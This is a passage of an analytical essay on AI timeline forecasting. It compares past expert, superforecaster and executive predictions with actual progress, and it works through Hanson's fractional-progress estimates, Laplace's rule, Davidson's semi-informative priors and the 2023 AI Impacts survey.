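The largest errors concern mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving an open problem of the difficulty of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The researchers had forecast a wait of about 29.5 years, and the actual wait was 1.75 years:

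1.75 ÷ 29.5 ≈ 0.06

Even with a wide spread around its median, that forecast would have given the actual outcome a low probability. Under the lognormal curve used earlier, with a median wait of 29.5 years, the chance of a solution within 1.75 years is about 0.2% if σ = 1 and 3% if σ = 1.5. The researchers of 2016 made a similar mistake about the easier task of proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal. They predicted 2066, and AI did it by 2026 at the latest, which gives a multiplier of at most 0.2.

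Later forecasters had more evidence but still underestimated the speed of progress. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' study gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially in solving one, by 2040. Todd, who had argued publicly that AGI might well arrive by 2030, gave AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who foresaw the progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed Schmidt's July 2025 forecast as fantasy.

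Todd made the same error in his forecast for FrontierMath, where it can be measured more closely. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. If 94% is close enough to 97%, AI took 13 months instead of the 53 to 64 he forecast, a multiplier of 0.20 to 0.25. Todd had doubted that the fast progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a speed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also assumed that a system that could solve hard problems with known answers might still lack original ideas.

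The multiplier of 0.06 is not suitable as a general correction, because a forecast of 2054 can have a realised multiplier in 2026 only if it was far too late. Other long forecasts from the same survey may yet prove too early. The fixed-date forecasts are better evidence of the usual error, and they give a multiplier much closer to 1.

### Whose forecasts were too slow

Todd compared several groups of forecasters over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. On LEAP, most people expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion may have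 been too high.

The heads of AI companies were the main group whose forecasts were too fast, though only slightly. Todd suggests that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. That is a multiplier of 1 to 3, with a midpoint of 2, which gives some support to doubling their timelines. Superforecasters were already too slow, so doubling their timelines would have made their forecasts less accurate.

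It is less clear how to treat a company head's longer forecasts. If delays are proportional to the forecast, a forecast of two years means two to six years. If they are a fixed slip of up to a year, it means two to three. Eighteen months of evidence is too little to tell which is right. Anthropic's prediction of what it calls powerful AI by early 2027 will soon provide a useful test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that happening at about 6%.

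Forecasts that something will happen within a year also fail fairly often. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. If an event doesn't happen within the twelve months predicted, the prediction was too early. This record is compatible with Todd's because a score can rise a little every month, while an event usually needs a particular company, court or government to act.

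### How a measured pace becomes a multiplier

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives enough dated figures to compare the pace of its scenario with that of actual events. In the scenario, the leading AI company's value reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication. On this measure, the actual pace was 2/6, or 33%, of the scenario's, which gives a timeline multiplier of 3.

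Results on other measures differed widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-Bench Verified rises by 13 points by mid-2025, but it actually rose by 2.5. Lifland and Kokotajlo had 15 such comparisons, seven of them about computing power. To stop computing power from dominating the result, they combined the measures by category, which gave an overall pace of 58 to 66% of the scenario's. Treating all 15 separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The same observations can therefore justify a multiplier from 1.2 to 1.7, depending on how they are combined.

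By August 2026, the AI Futures Project put actual progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, which means multiplying the scenario's timelines by 1.4 to 1.1. In the scenario, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. That would take 26 months at 90% of the scenario's pace, until around June 2027, or 33 months at 70%, until around January 2028.

The calculation assumes that the pace will not change. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the pace to slow, because spending on computing and the number of researchers could not keep growing so quickly. Allowing for this slowdown moved the scenario's takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, about a year later than the measured pace alone implied. But in November Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive of their August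 forecasts, the chance of so large a speedup by then was below 4%.

FutureSearch (2025), a company that worked on the scenario, forecast from the start that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the project's other forecasters expected. If every kind of progress took three times as long as in the scenario, the measured pace would be about 33% of the scenario's, but it has been more than twice that. FutureSearch could still be right if the delay comes from an obstacle near the end, which the measurements so far would not show.

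### Revisions by the scenario's authors

The scenario used its authors' most likely dates, which were earlier than their median forecasts. In April 2025, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, about five years away, compared with two in the scenario. Progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed is therefore slower than in the scenario but much faster than Lifland's median forecast implied.

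The AI Futures Project has published Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AGI medians as far back as it could trace them, though some of the early ones are reconstructions from answers to slightly different questions:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
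| Around January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

The multiplier this history implies depends on the starting date. In the three years from December 2022 to January 2026, Kokotajlo's date for AGI moved about three and a half years later, so AGI came no closer. A critic could cite that period to argue that his forecasts need a very large multiplier. But in the five years from November 2020, his date moved only half a year later, which suggests a multiplier of 1.1, and since 2018 it has moved forty years earlier. Lifland's date came 25 years closer between 2021 and January 2026, despite moving four years later during the last nine months.

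The 2026 revisions make it even harder to say whether lengthening the forecast was wise. In April 2025 the group's model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland moved his own forecast to 2030 in case the model was missing something, which made the wait about 1.4 times as long. In August 2026 he wrote that he was glad he had done so, because 2030 now looked closer to the truth. Three months later he and his colleagues were forecasting that a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. If they are right, both earlier dates for a superhuman coder were too late.

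These forecasters may have overreacted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. He points out that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can shift the date a lot, and that many people who revised their forecasts in November were reacting to news they should have taken into account months earlier.

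### Cars and robots

The best-documented forecasts that proved too early concern machines in the physical world. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has founded several robot companies, made a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored it every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) also checks 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that executives made around 2017. Eighteen had come due, some as much as seven years earlier, and by his standard none had come true. If an executive said at the start of 2017 that something would happen within two years, and it still had not happened nine years later, in January 2026, the multiplier was at least 4.5.

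How accurate Brooks's forecast looks depends heavily on what counts as self-driving. By the end of 2025, Waymo, Google's sister company, was carrying paying passengers in five American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Brooks does not count this as self-driving because the cars can ask remote staff for help. He had predicted that a taxi service with pickup and drop-off anywhere in part of a big city would come no earlier than 2032. By the start of 2025, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that seemed much like one, seven years after his forecast instead of at least 14. A passenger might therefore say that Brooks was too pessimistic by a factor of two, while Brooks can say that the service he predicted still doesn't exist.

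A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed why he cares about the difference. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked junctions across the city. A company can't do without these staff until its cars can handle rare days as well as ordinary ones.

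Household and delivery robots have made less progress. Brooks predicted that before 2028 no one would deploy a robot that could help elderly people wash and get out of bed, or one that could carry a parcel from a van into a house. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) declared both predictions correct 18 months early because he had seen no convincing demonstration of either robot. He thinks he was too optimistic about several other things. For example, he expected electric cars to make up 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027, and in 2025 their share was below 8.5%.

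Most of Brooks's predictions take the form "no earlier than", which makes them easier to get right. A prediction that home-care robots won't arrive before 2028 is right whether they arrive in 2029 or never. His record supports the claim that executives' forecasts were much too early. It can't show how late the machines will be, so it gives a minimum for the multiplier but not a best estimate.

*AI 2027* predicted that software agents for everyday chores, such as ordering food, would struggle to attract many users in 2025, and Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that they did. Coding agents spread much faster. By September, Anthropic's Claude Code was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. Todd, like most forecasters, correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now.

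### Checking the answer and deploying the machine

Brooks argues that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change move at different speeds, and that people make mistakes when they assume otherwise. The scored forecasts mostly support his argument. They lagged furthest behind actual progress on tasks where a computer or an expert can check the answer and nobody has to install anything.

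| Forecast | Is the result easy to check? | Does it need deployment? | Realised multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | Yes, compared with finding it | No | 0.06 |
| 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro | Yes | No | Below 0.1 |
| 97% on FrontierMath | Yes | No | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| AI companies' revenue in 2025 | Yes | Yes, as software | 0.7 |
| Earliest driverless-car promises | Only over many miles of driving | Yes, on public roads | At least 4.5 |

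Revenue doesn't fit a simple rule that deployment makes AI milestones arrive late. Customers had to change how they worked before they paid for AI, and they did so faster than even optimistic forecasters expected. A programmer can start using a coding agent in an afternoon and usually finds out quickly whether the code runs, while a driverless taxi company needs vehicles, permits, depots and a very low rate of serious mistakes. The delays seem to come more from physical equipment and serious failures than from the need for customers.

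Companies can train AI more easily on tasks whose answers a computer can check, which may make AI much better at those tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify than on METR's tasks. The post reports an earlier expectation of only about four times. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, it estimates that the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's.

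At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 20 takes about 16 months, and a further factor of two or three takes another four to six. AI's performance on easily checked programming would then be 19 to 21 months ahead of its performance on an AI company's ordinary work. The OpenAI figures discussed earlier suggest a longer lag. Someone who extrapolates from the easiest tasks should add this lag to the forecast.

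The kind of task may not explain the whole difference in the table, because the forecasters differ too. Executives made the driverless-car promises about their own projects, and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take (the planning fallacy). Outsiders made the forecasts about mathematics. Todd's comparison suggests that this difference matters, since company heads predicted slightly faster AI progress than occurred, while everyone else predicted slower progress than occurred over the same 18 months.

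### From benchmarks to a singularity

Accurate benchmark forecasts are little help in judging who is right about when HLMI will arrive. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. Both groups forecast the benchmarks about equally well, and the second group's small advantage could easily be chance. People can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about HLMI because they disagree about what the scores measure. Epoch AI gives Lifland and Ege Erdil as an example.

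RE-Bench consists of seven problems sampled from AI research. By the end of 2025, the best AI had scored above the human baseline on the problems its developers tried. Epoch AI warns that these scores do not mean AI can take over the research, because the problems, like METR's tasks, are much tidier than real work.

The benchmark record is still more relevant to a singularity than the record of driverless cars, at least for the first step. If AI that improves AI sets off a singularity, its first users will be the companies that built it. They can use a new system the day they finish training it, without needing permits or public roads, and can check much of its output by running the code. Outside experts' forecasts of that step resemble the forecasts that have recently underestimated how fast AI would progress. Company heads' forecasts have a worse record, so it makes sense to add some time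 to them.

HLMI and the full automation of labour require machines that can do physical work as well as desk work. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to match people at all desk work in 2030 and robots to match them at all manual work in 2036. A reader in 2026 who accepts the first date but multiplies the ten-year wait for the second by 2.5, based on Brooks's record, gets 2030 for desk work and 2051 for HLMI. Multiplying both waits by 2.5 would also delay desk work to 2036, which the recent scores don't support.

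Even the later date depends on people continuing to do the robotics research, as they did throughout the period Brooks has scored. AI that could do all desk work could also design robots and plan the factories that make them. Lifland shortens his takeoff estimate because he assumes AI will automate hardware research and production as well as software.

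## Estimates of a century or more from the pace of progress so far

Multiplying the wait an expert predicts rarely makes it longer than a century. Even tripling the wait until 2050, the Forecasting Research Institute panel's date, gives only 2098. People who expect human-level AI in the 2100s or later usually start from the record of AI research instead of expert dates. Some estimate how far researchers have come toward human-level AI and how long the rest will take at the same pace. Others use only the fact that researchers have been trying since 1956 and haven't succeeded. Both methods need very little information, and changing one assumption moves their answers by centuries.

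### Hanson's question

The economist Robin Hanson worked in AI from 1985 to 1993. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he guessed that the field had come 5 to 10% of the way from where it stood twenty years earlier to human-level ability, at least in the probability-related areas he knew best. He saw no noticeable acceleration, and a few colleagues with equally long careers roughly agreed. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, which is the source of the "two to four centuries" often attributed to Hanson. In 2012 he gave a looser estimate of at least a century and perhaps a great many.

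The method asks experts about the past of their own subfield, which they have watched, and not about the future of AI, which nobody has. Over the next five years Hanson put the question to researchers he met at conferences and workshops. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists their answers. In the selection below, the last column extends each researcher's pace in a straight line:

| Researcher | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Human level at that pace |
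|---|---|---|---|
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Before 1993 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | 2093 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | 2192 |
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 2392 |
| Wendy Hall, 2013 | Computer-assisted training | Less than 1% | After 3993 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Less than 0.5% | After 5997 |

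AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* did the same for the whole sample of about 15 people. The median wait was 372 years from 2020, which gives 2392, the same date that Mitchell's answer implies. The date would have been two centuries earlier if the median answer had been Shanahan's 10%, and nobody can measure the distance to human-level analogical reasoning well enough to tell 5% from 10%.

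### The same question in a larger survey

AI Impacts put a similar question to machine-learning researchers in its 2016 survey. Respondents compared where their area stood when they entered it, where it stood at the time of the survey, and where it would have to be for human-level performance. The median of 107 usable answers implied a wait of 36 years from 2020, a tenth of the figure from Hanson's sample. The resulting date, 2056, was also the median when AI Impacts asked directly for the year with even odds of high-level machine intelligence.

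Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, had already noticed that researchers' direct forecasts of thirty or forty years clashed with the 5 to 10% that Hanson was hearing. One possible explanation she gave was that his small sample happened to include people in slow subfields or people who were hard to impress. When AI Impacts compared the two surveys, Hanson pointed out another difference, which was that he had questioned only people with at least twenty years in their field.

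| Respondents | Number | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 years |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years | 8 | 142 years |
| Hanson's sample | About 15 | 372 years |

Experience clearly matters, but the veterans aren't necessarily right. Suppose a field's ability doubles every ten years and is two doublings short of human level, so the true wait is twenty years. A researcher who joined five years ago has seen the field cover 9% of the distance from her starting point to human level. If she assumes progress will continue at the same average rate, she will expect to wait 51 more years. A colleague who joined twenty years ago has seen it cover 20% of the distance from his starting point, and the same method leads him to expect 80 more. Both have judged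 past progress correctly but overestimate the wait, and his error is larger because his average includes more of the slow early years.

In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their area was speeding up, as did four of the nine people in Hanson's sample who answered that question. Acceleration could therefore explain much of the effect of experience. But the gap between 24 and 142 years is much wider than the gap in the example, so either progress had sped up more sharply or it looked more impressive to newcomers than it was. The sample of eight veterans is too small to determine which.

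### What a straight line assumes about computing

In the two decades before Hanson's estimate, the computing power available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold. They made the 5 to 10% progress he estimated with the help of that growth. Anyone who extends the same pace for 372 years has to assume that the growth continues or explain why the pace would hold without it.

The price of computation had been falling tenfold every 7.7 years. If that continued for 372 years, computation would become 10⁴⁸ times cheaper. A world economy growing by 3.5% a year would meanwhile have about 10⁵ times as much to spend. Together these changes would multiply the computation in the largest training run by about 10⁵³. OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took on the order of 10²³ operations to train, so the largest training run in 2392 would take about 10⁷⁶.

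For comparison, Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) cites an estimate by his colleague Ajeya Cotra that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹ operations, which was enough for evolution to produce human intelligence. At Hanson's pace, engineers would need 10³⁵ times as many, and computation would hit physical limits long before it became that cheap. The 2016 survey veterans' figure of 142 years implies roughly 10⁴³ operations, a hundred times evolution's total, which is high but not absurd.

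Research effort has also been growing exponentially, which is a problem for anyone who defends the long estimate by saying that AI lacks ideas rather than computing power. In Davidson's preferred source, the number of AI papers rises by 11.4% a year, which would multiply it by 10¹⁷ over 372 years. If these inputs stop growing much sooner, progress may slow, and then even the straight-line extrapolation is too optimistic. Hanson expects shrinking populations to slow innovation. Elsewhere he has suggested that better hardware drives much of the progress in algorithms, and has measured the distance to human-level AI in doublings of the world economy. He may therefore accept that human-level AI needs a vast increase in inputs, but he would then have to explain why engineers need so much more than evolution did.

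The alternative is that each further increase in computing and research covers more of the distance than the last. Suppose the first twenty years cover 5%, and the pace then grows by a factor *g* every twenty years. The whole distance takes

20 × log(1 + 20(*g* − 1)) ÷ log *g* years

and subtracting the first twenty gives the remaining wait:

| Growth in pace every 20 years | Remaining wait | Date, counting from 2012 |
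|---|---|---|
| None | 380 years | 2392 |
| Twofold | 68 years | 2080 |
| Fourfold | 39 years | 2051 |
| A thousandfold, in step with computing | 9 years | 2021 |

The prediction in the table's last row has already proved wrong, so ability does not grow in proportion to computing. But if the pace of progress doubles every twenty years, which is too gradual for many researchers to notice, the four-century estimate shrinks by three centuries.

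### How the estimate has fared

The system that most impressed Hanson at the 2012 conference wrote one-sentence descriptions of short videos. Human judges rated 27% of its video-sentence pairs as true and 8% as describing something worth mentioning. Commercial AI models now describe videos routinely. At Cardie's pace, which was fast for the sample, language processing should now be a third of the way to human level. That is hard to reconcile with AI that completes day-long programming tasks and that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 with a computer-checked proof. The slow estimates look more accurate for robotics. Aaron Dollar told Hanson in 2014 that robotic grasping had come less than 1% of the way, though he had noticed some acceleration, and home-care robots still haven't arrived.

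Hanson asked about subfields as people had defined them twenty years earlier, because with hindsight anyone can define an area in which progress was fast. This prevents cherry-picking, but it can also miss progress that comes from outside the old categories. Language models improved translation, question answering, analogy and programming together, whereas the survey treats progress in each subfield separately. AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level, and noted that some important subfields might not exist yet.

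Hanson has kept to a long timeline. Bergal (2019) reported after a conversation with him that he put human-level AI a century or even several centuries away and expected progress to come in small, steady steps rather than a few big jumps. Extrapolating progress in a straight line requires something like that assumption. Later, when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, Hanson gave a median of about 2150 in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* He was fairly sure that human-level AI wouldn't arrive in the next thirty years and offered to bet on it. His median is four decades earlier than even the 10% answers imply, perhaps because he thinks computer emulations of human brains are slightly more likely to reach human level first than systems like GPT-3.

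Hanson gave two reasons. Impressive demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950, and one of them drew him into AI research in 1983, when he wrongly thought human-level AI was near. And people pay very little for AI's work compared with human work, a share that he said had been rising very slowly. The first reason is a fair warning about demonstrations, but it applies less to work that customers pay for or proofs that a computer can check. On the second, OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, about a thousandth of the world economy. The share is still tiny, but it is no longer rising slowly, since those two companies and xAI together were earning less than a twentieth as much at the start of 2025.

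### Seventy years without success

The second method ignores how far AI has come. It uses a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Applied to AI, the method assumes that each year of research has the same unknown chance *p* of producing human-level AI, and initially treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

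Each failure makes high values of *p* less plausible. After *n* failures, the weight on each value is proportional to (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of *m* more failures is therefore

∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ d*p* ÷ ∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Most histories start the field with a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956, which makes seventy years of failure. The chance of none in the next *m* years is then 71/(71 + *m*). This falls to one half when *m* is 71, so the median date is 2097. The chance of waiting more than a hundred years is 71/171, or 42%, and the chance of success within ten years is 10/81, or 12%. The tail is so long that the mean wait is infinite.

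The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a different argument in 1993 that gives almost the same numbers. If someone observes a process at a moment that isn't special, that moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the process's lifetime. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that there was an even chance he was seeing it in the middle half of its existence. If he was, the wall would stand for another one third to three times its current age, or about 3 to 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

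Applied to AI, this reasoning gives a 41% chance that the search will last more than another hundred years, since that requires the first seventy years to be less than 70/170 of the total. The median remaining wait is seventy years. The search's total length follows the Pareto distribution from the discussion of drifting multipliers, with α equal to 1.

The estimate depends on what makes the present moment typical. A reader's comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* counts people instead of years. Late in the search, many more people wonder when AI will arrive than did early on. If their number grows exponentially until the end, half of them live during the last doubling. If it grows as fast as the number of AI papers, a doubling takes just over six years, so the median wait is six years rather than seventy. Neither way of counting is obviously right, and the argument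 gives no basis for choosing between them.

### What people knew at the start

Laplace's rule and Gott's argument both ignore everything people know about a process except its age. Davidson gives the example of a month-old building, which nobody would expect to last just one more month, because most buildings stand for decades. Applied to AI in 1956, before any failures, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten, though ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed so quickly.

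The rule is also sensitive to the length of a trial. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance of success in the first ten years rises from 91% to 99%. By now the trial length hardly matters, since monthly trials still give a 41% chance that success is more than a century away. The assumption that the first trial has a 50% chance of success matters much more.

Davidson therefore replaces it with a first-trial probability, the chance that the first year of research would have succeeded. If that is 1/*N*, then in his standard version the chance of *m* more failures after *n* failures is

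(*N* − 1 + *n*) ÷ (*N* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

It is as if *N* − 1 failures and one success had occurred before the field began. Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2.

| Chance of success in the first year | Median wait from 2026 | Chance of success within 10 years | Chance of more than 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 71 years | 12% | 42% |
| 1 in 100 | 169 years | 6% | 63% |
| 1 in 300 | 369 years | 3% | 79% |
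| 1 in 1,000 | 1,069 years | 1% | 91% |

With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the chance of waiting more than a century was already 75% in 1956. Seventy years of failure have raised it only to 79%. Anyone who is confident of a long wait on these grounds is therefore relying almost entirely on the initial assumption that AI would be very hard.

Davidson's own estimate is 1 in 300, within a preferred range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. He derived it from several reference classes. Scientific fields have often achieved their central aims, taking a median of 75 years in the 11 examples he lists, though the list leaves out fields that failed. A notable open conjecture in mathematics has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. Technologies that transform work and society have been so rare that he puts the yearly chance below 1 in 130. He calls all these arguments weak and says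 others could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the framework, warns that the choice of reference classes greatly affects the result.

### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is a poor measure of effort when a field is growing, so Davidson also ran the calculation with a trial defined as a 1% increase in all the research time ever spent on AI, and again with a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system. American research as a whole grew by about 4.3% a year, or roughly four research trials, while AI research grew by about 11%, or more than ten. He set the first-trial probability so that a field growing at the typical rate would get the same result as before, and AI's faster growth therefore raised its estimated chances.

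| What counts as a trial | Chance of AGI by 2036, as of 2021 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% | 1.5 to 9% |
| 1% more research time | 8% | 2 to 15% |
| 1% more computation in the largest system | 15% | 2 to 25% |

The computing figure is highest mainly because prices were falling and spending was rising quickly. It also partly reflects the possibility that the search only really began once computers were powerful enough, which would make most earlier failures irrelevant.

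Davidson combined the three, gave a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible, and reduced the weight of versions that had expected AGI before 2021. On this evidence alone, his central estimate of the chance of AGI was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35% for 2100. The central estimate leaves an 80% chance that AGI comes after 2100 or never.

A sceptic can get longer timelines from the same mathematics by dividing AGI into separate problems. If two independent problems both remain unsolved after seventy years of effort, Laplace's rule gives each a 58% chance of being solved within the next century, but only a 34% chance that both will be. With three problems, the chance falls to 20%. Davidson warns that independence is a strong assumption, because it means researchers learn nothing about how hard the other problems are by solving one. The calculation also assumes that several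 problems are still untouched, which only evidence about the state of AI can show.

### Updating on progress

Davidson describes his result as what someone could reasonably believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and had learned each year only how much work and computing had gone into AI, and that AGI had not arrived. This person would not know what AI systems such as ChatGPT can do. Davidson left out such evidence on purpose, to give readers a starting point they could adjust.

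In 2021 the most obvious adjustment was downwards, because AI was clearly not about to match people at everything. Davidson calculated that ruling out AGI before 2025 would lower his probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. His examples of tasks far beyond AI included writing a novel, running a company and conducting scientific research. AI has since done research that solved problems mathematicians had been stuck on for decades, so the same kind of evidence now points towards earlier dates.

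Bayes' rule shows how strongly such evidence can act. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI as capable as today's would be 20 times as likely to exist by now if AGI were less than ten years away as it would be if AGI were more than a century away, and five times as likely if AGI were between ten and a hundred years away. Multiplying each starting probability by these weights, and rescaling so that they add up to 100%, gives:

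| Time until AGI | Laplace, before | Laplace, after | 1 in 300, before | 1 in 300, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 years | 12% | 48% | 3% | 23% |
| 10 to 100 years | 46% | 44% | 19% | 42% |
| More than 100 years | 42% | 8% | 79% | 35% |

Someone who thinks that proofs and programs reveal little about the rest of human ability would choose weights closer to 1 and stay closer to the starting point. The number of years since 1956 is irrelevant to this disagreement about what AI's achievements mean.

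### Who has to prove what

Many people feel that forecasting human-level AI this century is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky tried to work out how much. He was then co-head of Open Philanthropy, which published Davidson's report, and he disclosed the connection. He interprets "that's too wild" as a claim about the starting probability, meaning that some simple way of looking at the matter makes the forecast seem very unlikely. In the same way, a founder's forecast that their start-up will become the next Google seems very unlikely because most start-ups don't.

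Karnofsky replies that people have not been trying to build AI for long enough for their failures to be strong evidence. If they had been trying for thousands of years, success in the next few decades would be unlikely. They have been trying for only a few decades, so the problem may still be one that takes a few decades to solve. A large share of the total effort will also come in the next few years. If total research effort keeps growing by 11.4% a year, the next six or seven years will add as much as the whole period since 1956.

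Karnofsky forecast that the chance of AI that can automate the work behind scientific and technological progress was more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Davidson's starting points for those years were 8%, 13% and 20%. Karnofsky concluded that the burden of proof was not enormous. Moving from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to two thirds (odds of 2 to 1) requires other evidence that is eight times as likely if AGI is coming this century as if it isn't. That is a substantial requirement, but much weaker than the one he accepts for his larger claim that this may be the most important century in history, for which he reckons the starting probability is about a hundred times too low.

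He concedes more to the sceptics on short timelines. The world economy has grown by only a few per cent a year for two centuries, which he says makes him especially doubtful of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036 or earlier.

Confident predictions of a long wait also need justification. To be 99% sure today that AGI is more than a century away, based only on how long the search has lasted, a person would have to assume that the chance of success in the first year, starting in 1956, was about 1 in 10,000. Davidson thinks it would be difficult to justify a figure below 1 in 3,000, and even 1 in 3,000 gives only 97% confidence, before counting anything AI has achieved.

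## How much probability surveys put beyond a century

The length of the search is little reason to be confident that human-level AI is more than a century away, but experts may have other reasons to expect a long wait. Survey medians don't show how many of them do. A median of 2047 is compatible with either almost no chance or a large chance of waiting until the 2120s. The probability also depends on what the experts are asked. In 2023, AI researchers on average gave roughly a one-in-six chance that machines would take more than a century to outperform people at every task, but nearly an even chance that they would take that long to outperform people in every occupation.

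### What researchers answered in 2023

AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Half of the respondents gave the number of years within which each milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the chance that HLMI would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years, and that full automation would arrive within 10, 20 and 50 years.

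Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the raw answers. These come from the people who gave years:

| Milestone | 15th percentile answer | Median answer | 85th percentile answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 50% chance | 7 years | 20 years | 50 years |
| HLMI, 90% chance | 15 years | 50 years | 100 years |
| Full automation, 50% chance | 20 years | 70 years | 200 years |
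| Full automation, 90% chance | 35 years | 100 years | 500 years |

At most about 15% of this group thought HLMI would take more than 50 years to become 50% likely, so only a small minority put that date more than a century away. At least 15% thought full automation would take 200 years or more to become 50% likely. Half of the group thought full automation would take 100 years or more to become 90% likely, so they saw at least a 10% chance that it would take a century or more.

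People who gave probabilities expected longer waits. Their median estimate of the chance of full automation within 50 years was only 10%, and at least 15% of them gave it no chance. The wait until a 50% chance of HLMI was 34 years in this group and 17 in the other. AI Impacts assigned people to the two formats at random, so the format alone doubled the wait. Nobody knows which format gives more accurate forecasts, and the published medians combine the two.

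### From three answers to a curve

Three answers per person aren't enough to read off a chance of waiting more than a century, so Grace and her colleagues turned each person's answers into a full probability curve. They used gamma distributions, a family of right-skewed curves with two adjustable numbers, and chose the curve that minimised the squared differences from the three stated probabilities. They then averaged everyone's curves year by year:

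F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) ÷ n

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability of arrival by year t on person i's curve. The published median is the year in which the average, F(t), reaches 50%.

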